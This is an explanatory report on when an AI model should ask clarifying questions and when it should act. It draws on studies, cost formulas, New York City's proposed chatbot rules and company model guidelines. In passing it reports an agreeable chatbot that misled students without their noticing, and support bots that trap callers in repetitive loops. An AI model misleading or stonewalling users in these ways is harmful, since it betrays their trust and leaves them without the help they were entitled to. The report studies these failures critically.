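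The assistant also needs a good reason to change its mind, and a test result is a better one than an annoyed "that's wrong". Suppose the assistant suspected an old stored page (A), and the owner reports that the button fails in a private window as well. If the owner did the test properly, the result rules out A and raises the probabilities of B and C from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that the owner would report a failure even though A is true, perhaps because they opened an ordinary window by mistake, the probability of A falls from 0.5 to about 0.09 (0.05 divided by 0.55).

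The retraction itself can be short:

> I was probably wrong about the old copy of the page, because the button fails in a private window too. You can stop reloading the page. Could you try the button in a different browser? If it works there, the fault is probably in the button's script.

In its reply, the assistant explains what was wrong and which result led it to change its answer, so the owner doesn't have to work out whether the old advice still applies. Giving the reason matters because people also cling to their own theories. One student in the study by Bo and colleagues was sure that a program did not have a certain fault, dismissed the chatbot's correct explanation that it did, and rated the chatbot unreliable. Users probably find it harder to dismiss a result they have seen for themselves.

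If the assistant changed something because of the wrong diagnosis, it should normally undo the change and say so, because rewriting a script that was never the problem can introduce a second fault. But the assistant should check first, since under A the earlier repair was right.

These recommendations follow from the experiments but go beyond them. Laban and Hayashi tested repeated facts, not apologies or explanations, and none of these studies compared ways of telling a real user that the diagnosis has changed.

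### When is a quick guess worth making?

Guessing has a reasonable defence. A quick attempt gives the user something to correct, as it did on the Microsoft support forum. It may also be right, and then the user doesn't have to answer a question.

This defence depends on the user noticing the error, and many don't. Most of the students with the agreeable chatbot did not realise it was misleading them, and users did not complain about many of the failures in the WildChat logs. It also depends on the assistant using the correction properly, and the multi-turn experiments suggest it may not.

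A wrong assumption also wastes more time when the attempt is large. A person who reads a long research report before discovering that it covers the wrong patients has lost much more time than a question would have taken, and the agent must then repeat the work. Stating the assumption in the finished report doesn't fully solve this, because the user sees it only after the work is done. In three of the four conditions in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports in which the agent showed no awareness of the gap in the request. This doesn't mean that stating assumptions makes reports worse, since agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large.

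Guessing therefore makes most sense when the attempt is quick and easy to undo, and the user can see at once whether it worked. Asking the shop owner to open a private window meets all these conditions. But if the assistant changes the payment settings and says the checkout is fixed, the owner can't tell at once whether that's true. Their own test order might go through while customers' cards still fail, and they might not discover the mistake until they've gone a week without sales.

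## What does asking too many questions cost?

An assistant that is unsure can ask instead of guessing, but every question takes the user time and effort to answer. The shop may lose orders while its owner types a reply, and answering is especially hard if the owner has to find another device or look up a setting. Asking about something the owner has already said makes the assistant seem not to have listened. Owners who don't know the answer may invent one to get past the question. Eventually they may stop replying, as Mozilla users did with half of developers' questions about bugs.

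Each of these problems is probably worse for someone who is upset. The shop owner has already been through one failed round of help and suspects that the assistant doesn't keep its word. This is an inference from their situation, not a measured result.

### How people react to good and poor questions

Studies of web search provide some of the best evidence on how people react to questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2023) had 89 paid crowd workers look up everyday topics, such as a trip to Bellevue in Washington State. Some saw no clarifying questions, and the others saw questions that experts and pilot users had rated as poor, middling or good. For the Bellevue trip, a good question asked which Bellevue they meant and offered five choices, while a poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

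| What people saw | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) | Found it helpful | Average session | Relevant results found per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 3.33 | 25% | 67 seconds | 1.7 |
| Only poor questions | 3.00 | 22% | 69 seconds | 1.9 |
| Only middling questions | 3.63 | 50% | 56 seconds | 1.7 |
| Only good questions | 3.65 | 72% | 90 seconds | 2.0 |
| A question with every search, including a good one | 3.32 | 62% | 109 seconds | 1.4 |

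People who got a question with every search took longer and worked less efficiently than people who got none, and they were no more satisfied. A good question also did little to make up for an earlier poor one. Satisfaction averaged 3.04 in sessions where a good question followed a poor one, compared with 2.97 where a second poor question followed.

These differences are suggestive at best. The researchers report no significance test for satisfaction, individual ratings varied by about a point, and the differences in session length could be due to chance. People who saw only poor questions even found relevant results slightly faster than people who saw none, presumably because they ignored most of the questions. Across the study, people clicked an answer to 26% of the poor questions and 63% of the good ones. A question is easy to ignore on a search page because the results are still there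 below it. In a chat, the assistant may do nothing until the user replies, so a poor question probably does more harm.

In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) also found that good questions improved both satisfaction and search performance. But middling questions did harm, and they concluded that people might be better off with no question than with a poor or middling one. The two studies therefore agree about good and poor questions but disagree about middling ones.

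### Answers that mislead the assistant

People also give wrong answers. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu's *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* describes an online experiment from August 2020 in which a system asked people about a product they were trying to find. Between 12% and 17% of their answers contradicted the product's description. The figures don't show why, but some people may have misread the question or not known the answer, and others may have picked anything to move on.

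A made-up answer can be worse than no answer. Suppose the assistant asks whether the shop owner has cleared the old copy of the page, and the owner is so fed up that they would say "yes" whether or not they had. Like the owner's anger, that answer is no evidence about the cause, so the probability of A should stay at 0.5. An assistant that accepts the answer will rule out A, which is the true cause half the time. If the owner had not replied, the assistant would still treat the cause as uncertain.

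### What questions recover in long tasks

A question can be more disruptive when an agent is partway through a long task, because the work stops until someone replies. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, February 2026), a study from the company Scale AI, measured how much questions help in such tasks and how the questions go wrong.

The team started with tasks that agents could complete, at least in part, and removed information from them in three steps:

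1. A language model picked out the separate facts in the instructions and classed each as part of the goal, a constraint, an input or background context. It scored each fact for criticality (how badly the task would go without it) and guessability (how easily an agent could work it out), both from 0 to 1. It then ranked the facts by criticality × (1 − guessability), so an essential fact that nobody could guess scored 1.
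2. The model deleted one or two of these facts from the instructions.
3. Agents attempted each altered task several times. The team called a task "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed, "divergent" if some succeeded and the results varied, and "benign" if the agents reliably succeeded anyway. It discarded any task that the deletion had turned into a different but valid one, such as finding all users instead of users aged 18 to 34.

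In a side test on office tasks, vague details hurt performance more than missing ones. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of the tasks when details were deleted, but on only 19.2% when they were replaced with vague phrases such as "the file". The researchers suggest that agents are more likely to notice a missing detail, but often confidently misinterpret a vague one.

The finished collection has 285 altered tasks: 100 that require online tools, 85 office tasks in a simulated company and 100 code repairs. Agents could question a simulated user, played by GPT-4.1, which had the complete instructions and could supply only the removed details. These are the results for the online-tool tasks, where success means that at least one of three attempts worked:

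| Model | Complete instructions | Details removed | Details removed, could ask | Trials in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking recovered between 43% and 67% of the lost successes. It helped less on the office tasks, where average success rose from 30% to 37%, still well below the 66% reached with complete instructions. On the code repairs, average success rose from 73% to 79%. Nearly all of that gain came from GPT-5.2, which rose from 69% to 91%. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its code-repair trials, while the other three models asked in at most 12%. Asking often can therefore be the right choice for an agent.

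But many of GPT-5.2's questions achieved little. It gained 32 points on the online-tool tasks, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5, while asking more than twice as many questions. On the 20 benign tasks in that group, which it could complete without asking, its success fell from 95% to 85% when it could ask questions. That is a difference of only two tasks, so it may be chance.

Agents ask fewer questions when their instructions describe the user as busy. Over 300 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told the user was a busy executive. Its average progress was 64.9% with the waiting user and 56.0% with the executive. With the ordinary instructions it asked 186 questions and reached 62.6%, so the 80 extra questions it asked the waiting user added only 2.3 points. A developer could try telling the model that a frustrated user has little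 patience left, though this would lead to some failures. Whether fewer questions would justify those failures depends on how much an interruption burdens the user, which the study did not measure.

### How the questions went wrong

Pu and colleagues also had a language model look for seven kinds of fault in each trial that contained a question. A trial could have more than one fault.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
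|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly put (vague, several questions in one, or too closed) | 97% | 77% | 63% | 52% | 45% |
| Aimed at the wrong information | 47% | 46% | 39% | 36% | 35% |
| Too many questions | 38% | 22% | 15% | 12% | 8% |
| Too few questions | 21% | 25% | 25% | 27% | 31% |
| Misread the answer | 30% | 22% | 13% | 12% | 8% |
| Failed to use the answer properly | 15% | 10% | 7% | 11% | 12% |
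| Asked at the wrong time or in a poor order | 4% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 most often asked too much, and the Gemini models most often asked too little. The Gemini figures probably understate how often those models asked too little, because they leave out trials with no questions, and Gemini 3 Flash asked nothing in half of its trials. An agent can also do both at once, for example by asking five questions about a file's format and none about which file to use.

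Among trials where the task failed, the share with too few questions rose from 26% to 48% on average, and the share with badly aimed questions rose from 41% to 58%. Poor questions may well have caused some of those failures, but some of the labels depend on how the trial went. For example, a trial could be marked as having too many questions because they had improved the result too little, so a failed trial was more likely to get that label.

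The most common fault was the compound question, which bundles several questions together. An assistant might ask the shop owner:

> Which browser are you using, have you cleared your cache, does it happen on your phone too, and has your payment company changed anything?

If the owner replies "yes", the assistant can't tell which question they answered. If they reply "chrome", they have answered only the easiest one, and the assistant must ask the others again or do without the answers. The message also looks like a form, and the owner may stop at the word "cache" before they reach the question about the phone, which they could easily have answered.

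*LHAW* doesn't show that compound questions do harm, because a simulated user can answer four questions as easily as one. GPT-5.2 asked its questions badly in nearly every trial and still gained as much as any other model. When replies are slow, as on a bug tracker where an answer may take hours, one numbered list is easier on the user than four separate messages. In a live chat with someone who is already annoyed, a single question is usually better.

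### Questions the assistant shouldn't need to ask

Even one clear question wastes the user's time if they have already answered it. The shop owner has said that nothing happens when they click, so asking "What happens when you click the button?" would make it seem that nobody had read their message. The frustrated callers in the appointment study had the same experience when the system offered times they had just ruled out. If the assistant needs more detail, it can show what it has understood: "You said nothing happens when you click. Is it the same on your phone?"

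The assistant should also investigate before asking, as the Claude Sonnet agents did when they read the code. It can read the button's script and may be able to check the payment company's records for rejected requests. But it can't see what the owner's browser has stored, so only the owner can do the private-window test. A search that takes the assistant a minute could reduce four questions to one. It won't always find the cause, since a button that works in the assistant's browser may still fail in the owner's.

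### Loops with no way out

A scripted support system can make people answer the same questions repeatedly without reaching anyone who can help. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (November 2026) describes a complaint from an anonymous New Yorker about a pharmacy's automated phone line. After yelling at it for more than four minutes, the caller wanted only a voicemail inbox, not even a human.

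They were commenting on rules that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed on 20 October 2026. Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026), from a campaign group, says that the city drew on the group's research with Columbia Law School into such "doom loops". The rules would affect businesses in several ways:

- They would have to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a person. Failing to do so would be a deceptive trade practice, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, a law firm's summary. This applies to phone menus as well as AI chatbots.
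- They would have to let customers talk to a person instead, as Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, adds that the transfer would have to be quick if the chatbot can't do what the customer asks.
- Their automated systems would have to help in a "reasonable and timely manner", without repeatedly sending people to menus that don't answer their question or giving irrelevant or incorrect replies.
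- A business that offered none of the specified routes to a person would face a presumption that it was deceiving customers, which it could try to rebut.
- They would have to count the conversations that involve someone who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours.

The last requirement could expose failures that look like successes in a company's records. If the shop owner said "ok thanks" on Monday and wrote "STILL broken" on Tuesday, Monday's conversation did not solve the problem. But Chatbots Behaving Badly points out that the required logs would show only whether a customer reached a person, not whether that person fixed anything.

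The proposal concerns customer service, so it might cover a support bot run by the owner's shop platform but not a general-purpose assistant. In either case, a user who asks for a person should not have to answer more diagnostic questions first. The assistant can pass on its summary of the case, or the person who takes over will probably ask for everything again.

### Do people mind questions that help?

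Many people seem willing to answer questions if they can see that answering brings them closer to a solution. In the 2020 product-search experiment, people answered 11 to 21 questions on average, most carried on until they reached the product, and 66% to 84% found the system helpful. The searchers who saw only good questions gave the highest satisfaction ratings in their study. The gym employees also preferred FeedAIde to a plain text box, despite its follow-up questions.

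This is decent evidence that calm people accept useful questions, but weak evidence about angry people. The searchers and the gym employees were working on problems set by researchers, and no earlier fix had failed. Even in the product search, some people stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. These results don't show that the shop owner will put up with 11 questions about a button.

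The owner also can't see why a question is useful. "Which browser are you using?" could be the quickest way to test for B, yet sound like the start of a script. The assistant can briefly explain the question by saying, "Which browser are you using? The button may not work in all of them." It's unclear whether the explanation makes an angry person more willing to answer, but it takes only a few seconds to read.

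## When should an assistant ask, and when should it act?

A question is worth asking if it saves the user more than it costs them. That depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong
- L, the cost of a wrong attempt
- q, the chance that the user's answer settles the cause
- c, the cost of asking

If the assistant acts on its best guess at once, the expected cost is p × L. If it asks first, the user pays c for certain. With probability q, the answer settles the cause and there is no wrong attempt. Otherwise the assistant has to guess after all, with the same expected cost as before. Asking therefore costs c + (1 − q) × p × L in total, which is less than p × L when:

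q × p × L > c

For the shop owner, the most likely cause is an old stored page (A), with probability 0.5, so p is also 0.5. Suppose the owner loses 20 minutes to a wrong attempt and 2 minutes to a question, and the answer identifies the cause 60% of the time. Acting then loses 10 minutes on average. Asking loses 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 minutes, so the assistant should ask. If a wrong attempt loses only 3 minutes, acting loses 1.5 minutes on average and asking loses 2.6, so the assistant should act. The two options lose the same time on average when a wrong attempt loses 6 minutes 40 seconds.

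### What the formula leaves out

Most answers narrow down the possible causes without settling on one. For example, a failure in the private-window test rules out A but leaves the script (B) at 0.6 and the payment company (C) at 0.4, so the assistant would try B and be wrong four times in ten. Overall, the test cuts the chance of a wrong first attempt from 0.5 to 0.2. This 60% reduction makes it as valuable as a question that settles the cause 60% of the time. So q is more accurately the share of wrong attempts that a question prevents.

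The formula also counts only the first wrong attempt. If the assistant tries A, then B, then C, and each failure wastes 20 minutes, the expected loss is 14 minutes, not 10. It is still 6 minutes if the assistant starts with the private-window test, so the formula understates the advantage of asking.

False answers, by contrast, reduce the advantage of asking. Suppose six answers in ten settle the cause, one points to the wrong cause, and three don't help. Asking then takes 2 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 7 minutes on average, which is still less than 10.

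Using a single value for L is another simplification, since reloading a page takes a minute but rewriting a script can break something else. It can make sense to try a quick, safe fix for an unlikely cause before a slow or risky fix for a likely one.

Irreversible actions have a very high L. Suppose the assistant is 98% sure that it should overwrite the shop's payment settings, but recovering from a mistake would take ten hours. The expected loss is 12 minutes if it acts and 6.8 minutes if it asks, so it should ask even though it is almost certain.

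When a user loses patience, both c and L can rise. Suppose a question has a one-in-ten chance of making the owner give up, and that they would lose an hour by giving up. This adds 6 minutes to c, and acting becomes the better choice. But if another failed fix has a three-in-ten chance of making them give up, that adds 18 minutes to L, and asking is better again.

| Situation | p | L | c | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
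|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 6 | Ask |
| Quick attempt | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.6 | Act |
| Irreversible change, 98% sure | 0.02 | 600 | 2 | 12 | 6.8 | Ask |
| A question may drive the owner away | 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 10 | 12 | Act |
| A failed fix may do so too | 0.5 | 38 | 8 | 19 | 15.6 | Ask |

All losses are in minutes, and q is 0.6 throughout. The figures are invented, but the last two rows show why a user's anger isn't always a reason to ask less. That depends on whether the user would find a question or another failed fix harder to tolerate.

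### How people make the same choice

People seem to make a rough version of this comparison. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, February 2026) reports two experiments on when people ask a clarifying question.

In the first, 125 people chose replies in short scenes, such as one in which a customer asks a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bar had either two or four drinks of each kind, such as cocktails and soft drinks. The customer was equally likely to want either kind or almost certain to want one of them. When there were many drinks, participants asked more often if they were unsure what the customer wanted. When there were few, being unsure made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they tended to list all the drinks instead.

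In the second experiment, 120 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to respond to a command in various ways. In one scene, a friend says, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Opening the wrong cabinet would do little harm, but in another scene a mistake meant breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. A little uncertainty, as with two cabinets, raised the rating for asking by about 20 points compared with none, but more uncertainty had no further effect. The risk of a serious mistake raised it by only 4.5 points.

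The second experiment is weak support for the formula. The formula multiplies p by L, so doubt should matter much more when mistakes are serious. But a little uncertainty raised the rating for asking by 21 points when mistakes were serious and by 19 when they were minor. The first experiment fits better, but it varied the burden of a long answer, not the harm from a mistake. Participants were also responding to imagined scenes, so a question took none of their time or effort.

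To explain the first experiment, the researchers built a model based on expected regret, which is how much worse an action is, on average, than the action one would choose with full information. In the formula, p × L is the expected regret of acting on the best guess.

Their model also includes a third option, the complete answer. Suppose a perfectly matched reply is worth 1 and a mismatched one 0. If the customer is equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink, listing only cocktails has an expected regret of 0.5. Listing everything always includes what the customer wants, but takes longer. If the extra time lowers the value of the reply by 0.1, the regret is 0.1, and the bartender should list everything. If it lowers the value by 0.8, guessing is better, but its regret of 0.5 may be high enough to justify a question. The chance of asking rises gradually with the regret of the best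 available reply, and reaches one half when that regret equals a threshold.

### Options between asking and acting

An assistant often has a better option than just asking a question or just guessing. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, includes several examples (OpenAI, 2025).

The first is to look for the answer elsewhere. OpenAI tells the assistant to fill gaps from context, files or the web, and to question the user only if it is still uncertain. If the assistant checks the payment company's records and finds no rejected requests, that rules out C and raises the probability of A to 0.625 and of B to 0.375. The expected time lost by acting then falls from 10 minutes to 7.5. The private-window test also becomes more useful, because its result now distinguishes the two remaining causes, and the time lost by asking is then only 2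 minutes.

The assistant can also state an assumption and proceed. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, OpenAI wants the assistant to list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant a different Rochester. The assistant can do this even when the user has restricted the format. In another example, a developer asks for translated code and nothing else, and the assistant uses a code comment to state which environment it assumed.

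Stating an assumption helps only if the user can tell when it is wrong. If the assistant writes, "I'm assuming you mean the 'Pay now' button," the shop owner can correct it immediately. But the owner probably can't tell whether "I'm assuming the payment company is accepting the requests" is true, so the assistant should check that kind of assumption itself.

A third option is to make a reversible attempt, which keeps L low. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from newsletters. The assistant proposes to archive the emails instead, and to show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing. OpenAI also recommends asking questions and doing preliminary work at the same time where possible, so that the user doesn't have to wait. For the shop owner, that might look like this:

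> Could you open your shop in a private window, click "Pay now" and tell me what happens? While you do that, I'll check the button's script on a test copy of your site. I won't change the live shop yet.

If the cause turns out to be A, the assistant has wasted some of its own time but almost none of the owner's.

The assistant can also offer alternatives. If a user asks who is on the Giants' roster, it can name the baseball and football teams the user might mean, or answer directly if it remembers which one the user supports. This works well when the options are few and short, as they were for the bartender. An annoyed shop owner would find three full sets of repair instructions much harder to use, especially since two would be for the wrong cause.

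Handing over to a person is best when the assistant lacks the access or authority to solve the problem. If the payment company has locked the shop's account, asking the owner more questions won't unlock it. But if reaching a person takes 30 minutes, handing over immediately is worse than asking (6 minutes) or acting (10 minutes) in the main example. Handing over makes more sense once the assistant has run out of tests that the owner can do.

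### Can a model tell how unsure it is?

The formula needs an estimate of p, which the assistant usually has to provide. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, April 2025) proposed INTENT-SIM, a method that estimates uncertainty by simulating what different users might mean. The model writes a clarifying question and then answers it several times in the user's place. If the answers mostly agree, one meaning probably dominates and the assistant can go ahead. If they vary widely, it is better to ask. For example, "Who won the US Open?" could refer to the men's or the women's singles, and the simulated answers should reveal that.

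The method tries to separate uncertainty caused by an ambiguous request from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. Asking the user a question helps only with the first. If a model has never learned who won the women's singles, finding out that the user meant that event won't help it answer. In the formula, q would be close to zero, even though the model is very likely to be wrong.

Zhang and Choi let each method ask about only a fixed share of requests, so it had to choose the ones where an answer would help most. The tasks were answering questions, translating ambiguous sentences and judging whether one sentence follows from another. INTENT-SIM did best in four of the six combinations of model and task. The scores are less useful today than the idea, because the models, from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, are now very old.

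Their results also show why an ambiguous request doesn't always need a question. On general-knowledge questions, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points when the researchers counted every possible meaning equally, but by only 10.0 points when they used the meanings people were likely to intend. In many cases, the model could assume the usual meaning.

A model also has to be able to use the answer to a clarifying question. With clarification, GPT-3 preferred the correct translation 85.8% of the time, up from 50.0%. The smaller Llama 2 model's rate fell from 50.0% to 43.2%, which the researchers attribute to its weak translation ability. GPT-3.5 was given the possible meanings when it wrote the questions and answers for these tests, so clarification would probably help less in real exchanges.

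INTENT-SIM would need adapting for the shop owner, because the uncertainty is mainly about the cause of the problem. The model would have to simulate what the owner might report after a test. But those simulated reports depend on the model's own estimate of which causes are likely. If it wrongly treats cause A as almost certain, most of its simulated owners will report that the button works in a private window, and it will conclude that it doesn't need to ask.

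This is a problem of calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the causes it rates as 70% likely are correct 70% of the time. Suppose the assistant estimates p as 0.1 when it is really 0.5. It calculates that a question would save 0.6 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.2 minutes, which is less than the 2 minutes the question takes, so it acts without asking. The owner then loses 10 minutes on average, instead of the 6 they would lose if it asked.

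Small errors in estimating p, the assistant's chance of being wrong, often don't change the decision. In the main example, asking is the better choice for any p above about 0.17, so an assistant that estimates 0.3 instead of 0.5 still decides correctly. But when the change is irreversible and a mistake wastes ten hours, the threshold is about 0.6%. The assistant would then have to distinguish a 0.3% chance of being wrong from a 1% chance, and a developer would need many hundreds of similar cases with confirmed causes to check that it can. A fixed rule to get confirmation before any irreversible change is safer than relying on the calculation.

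The list of causes may also be incomplete. If there is a 20% chance that the cause is something else, such as an ad blocker, the probability of A falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and p rises to 0.6. An assistant that considers only A, B and C will be overconfident, however carefully it compares them. The other inputs are also uncertain, because q depends on what the user can answer and c depends on how much patience they have left.

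### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

AI companies have written rules for this decision, but without numbers. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told the assistant to "weigh the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user". This is essentially the formula in words, without q. Under the Spec, the assistant should by default attempt the task and mention what information would improve the result, unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too ambiguous or difficult.

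OpenAI's examples don't always make clear when to ask and when to act. If a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband, OpenAI says the assistant should ask about the tone and any special memories, and it counts a generic card as a violation. But a draft takes seconds to read and gives the user something to react to, so a short draft followed by a question seems to fit OpenAI's advice at least as well.

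OpenAI distinguished between agent actions that a request logically requires and actions that go beyond it. The assistant should announce required actions but needn't wait for approval, while actions beyond the request need confirmation. Repairing the button's script would probably be required if the script is known to be faulty, but switching the shop to another payment company would go beyond the request. OpenAI also warned that too many trivial confirmations could train users to approve everything automatically.

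OpenAI has since revised the document at least three times. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when a user is wrong about what has broken. The October 2026 version, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to judge what people want. A record of the last conversation would be very useful in the shop owner's case because it could show what the earlier fix changed.

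In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the model should cover the possible readings of an ambiguous question if it can, and ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. It should also consider what the user might want after thinking more carefully, but not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz found the old and new versions of the Model Spec similar in philosophy and practice. One of his criticisms is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

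The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 distinguishes between a person's immediate desires, their final goals and their background preferences, which are unstated standards they expect a reply to meet. The shop owner's background preferences probably include keeping the same prices, design and payment company. A repair could fix the button and the payments and still annoy the owner by changing the look of the shop.

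Under the constitution, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time in a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible. It should take special care before a potentially destructive action, when pausing is most likely to be worthwhile.

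OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to look beyond the user's literal words without inventing wishes for the user. They also prefer reversible steps and accept that some questions waste people's time. Their documents differ more in approach, and Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's emphasis on rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

Neither company specifies how much ambiguity justifies a question, or how much weight to give a user's time against the risk of a mistake. Their documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version that its models did not yet fully follow it.

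"Just FIX IT" shows how much is left to the model's judgement. In the October 2025 version, the advice on clarifying questions was a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction, which context alone can override, so the assistant could reasonably take the shop owner's tone as a request for fewer questions. No user could override the principle on controlling side effects until October 2026, when OpenAI moved it to a level where users can override it, but only explicitly. An angry demand for a fix doesn't explicitly permit risky changes to the shop, so the assistant should still ask before making one.

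## Which question should it ask?

An assistant can compare possible questions by how much each would narrow down the cause and how likely this user is to answer it correctly. Information theory provides a way to measure the first and combine it with the second.

### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain the assistant is about the cause. To calculate it, multiply each cause's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, add up the results and reverse the sign:

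H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The shop owner's problem has three possible causes: an old stored page (A, probability 0.5), a failing script (B, 0.3) and a rejected payment request (C, 0.2). The entropy is 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464, or about 1.49 bits. It would be 0 bits if the cause were certain and 1.58 bits if all three were equally likely.

A question's information gain is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it. Suppose the assistant asks, "Does it work after a full reload?" A "yes" has a probability of 0.5 and would leave A as the only possibility, with no uncertainty. A "no" would leave B at 0.6 and C at 0.4, an entropy of 0.97 bits. Entropy is about 1.49 bits before the question and averages about 0.49 bits after the answer, so its information gain is 1.00 bit.

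Asking "Which browser version do you have?" gains 0.88 bits of information if the answer shows for certain whether B is the cause. Asking "Do you see a payment error?" gains 0.72 bits if the answer shows for certain whether C is the cause. Both assumptions are generous, since the assistant would have to know which versions break the script, and a rejected payment doesn't always produce a visible error.

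A higher gain means fewer questions for the owner. If the assistant starts with the reload, it finds the cause after one question half the time and after two otherwise, an average of 1.5. On average, it takes 1.7 questions if it starts with the browser version and 1.8 if it starts with the payment error.

### Allowing for what the user can answer

These figures assume that the owner always answers correctly. The owner can probably reload a page and look for an error message, so suppose that answerability is 0.9 for both of those questions. The owner is much less likely to know the browser's version number, so suppose 0.3 for that one. Multiplying gain by answerability changes the order:

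| Question | Isolates | Gain (bits) | Answerability | Gain × answerability | Gain if the owner guesses when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work after a full reload? | A | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Do you see a payment error? | C | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Which browser version do you have? | B | 0.88 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The technical question drops from second place to last. The multiplication is exact if owners who can't answer say so, because "I don't know" doesn't change the probabilities. But frustrated owners may guess. The last column assumes that owners who don't know will guess, and that their answers are equally likely to point to the cause or not. The assistant can't tell these guesses from real answers, which makes the browser question almost worthless. The assistant should therefore make it easy to reply "not sure".

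Rewording a question can make it easier to answer, but it may also change what the question tests. Users can answer "Does it work in a different browser?" without knowing a version number. As an opening question, though, it can't distinguish A from B, because a different browser wouldn't have the old copy and might not have the faulty script either. It is a good question once a reload has failed and only B and C remain.

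One shortcut is to ask about something closely related to what the user has already mentioned. *PassiveQA* (April 2026) describes a question-answering system that asks about whichever missing detail is most similar in meaning to the details it already has. For the shop owner, that would favour asking about the click over the payment company's settings.

### How a model can choose by information gain

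An assistant rarely starts with a tidy list of three causes. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (August 2025), in *BED-LLM*, showed how a language model can produce the list and the estimates itself, without extra training:

1. The model lists possible solutions. The method discards any that contradict earlier answers and treats the rest as equally likely.
2. The model proposes a varied set of multiple-choice questions.
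3. For each question, the model predicts how the user would answer if each possible solution were true. The method uses these predictions to calculate the information gain.
4. The assistant asks the question with the highest gain, records the answer and starts again.

In step 3, the method scores a question by taking the uncertainty about its answer and subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the solution were already known. The researchers illustrate this with a game of guessing a famous person. "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits, because the candidates split almost evenly and each has a clear answer. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits, because the answer would be almost as hard to predict even if you knew who the person was. Asking for a browser version has the same problem when the user can only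 guess it.

The team tested the method on 20 Questions, a game in which one player identifies something by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. A second model was given the target and answered the questions. The questioners were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 72B, all now old. When told only to ask informative questions, GPT-4o identified 45 of 100 animals. It identified 83 when it chose whichever question split the candidates most evenly, and 93 with the full method. Across all the models and three kinds of target, the full method beat simple prompting by an average of 37.4 percentage points.

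Keeping track of earlier answers mattered most. When the researchers stopped discarding candidates that contradicted those answers, GPT-4o's score on animals fell from 93 to 25. When the model had the same questions to choose from but picked the one it judged most informative, it scored 70. The advantage was smaller when the task was to learn someone's taste in films, where answers are less clear-cut. Diagnosing a broken checkout probably falls between these two tasks.

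Medical diagnosis is a closer comparison, because patients also describe symptoms without knowing the cause. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, February 2026) had Llama 3.3 70B question simulated patients in 469 cases. For each likely disease, the system proposes a question that could rule out the leading diagnosis or support a less likely one. It then asks the question with the highest information gain, treating closely related diseases as nearly the same.

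In one case, a 50-year-old man had severe pain in the lower chest. Without this method, the model asked mostly about the heart, lungs and blood vessels, and diagnosed a heart problem. With it, the model also asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he felt sick and whether he had drunk alcohol, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis.

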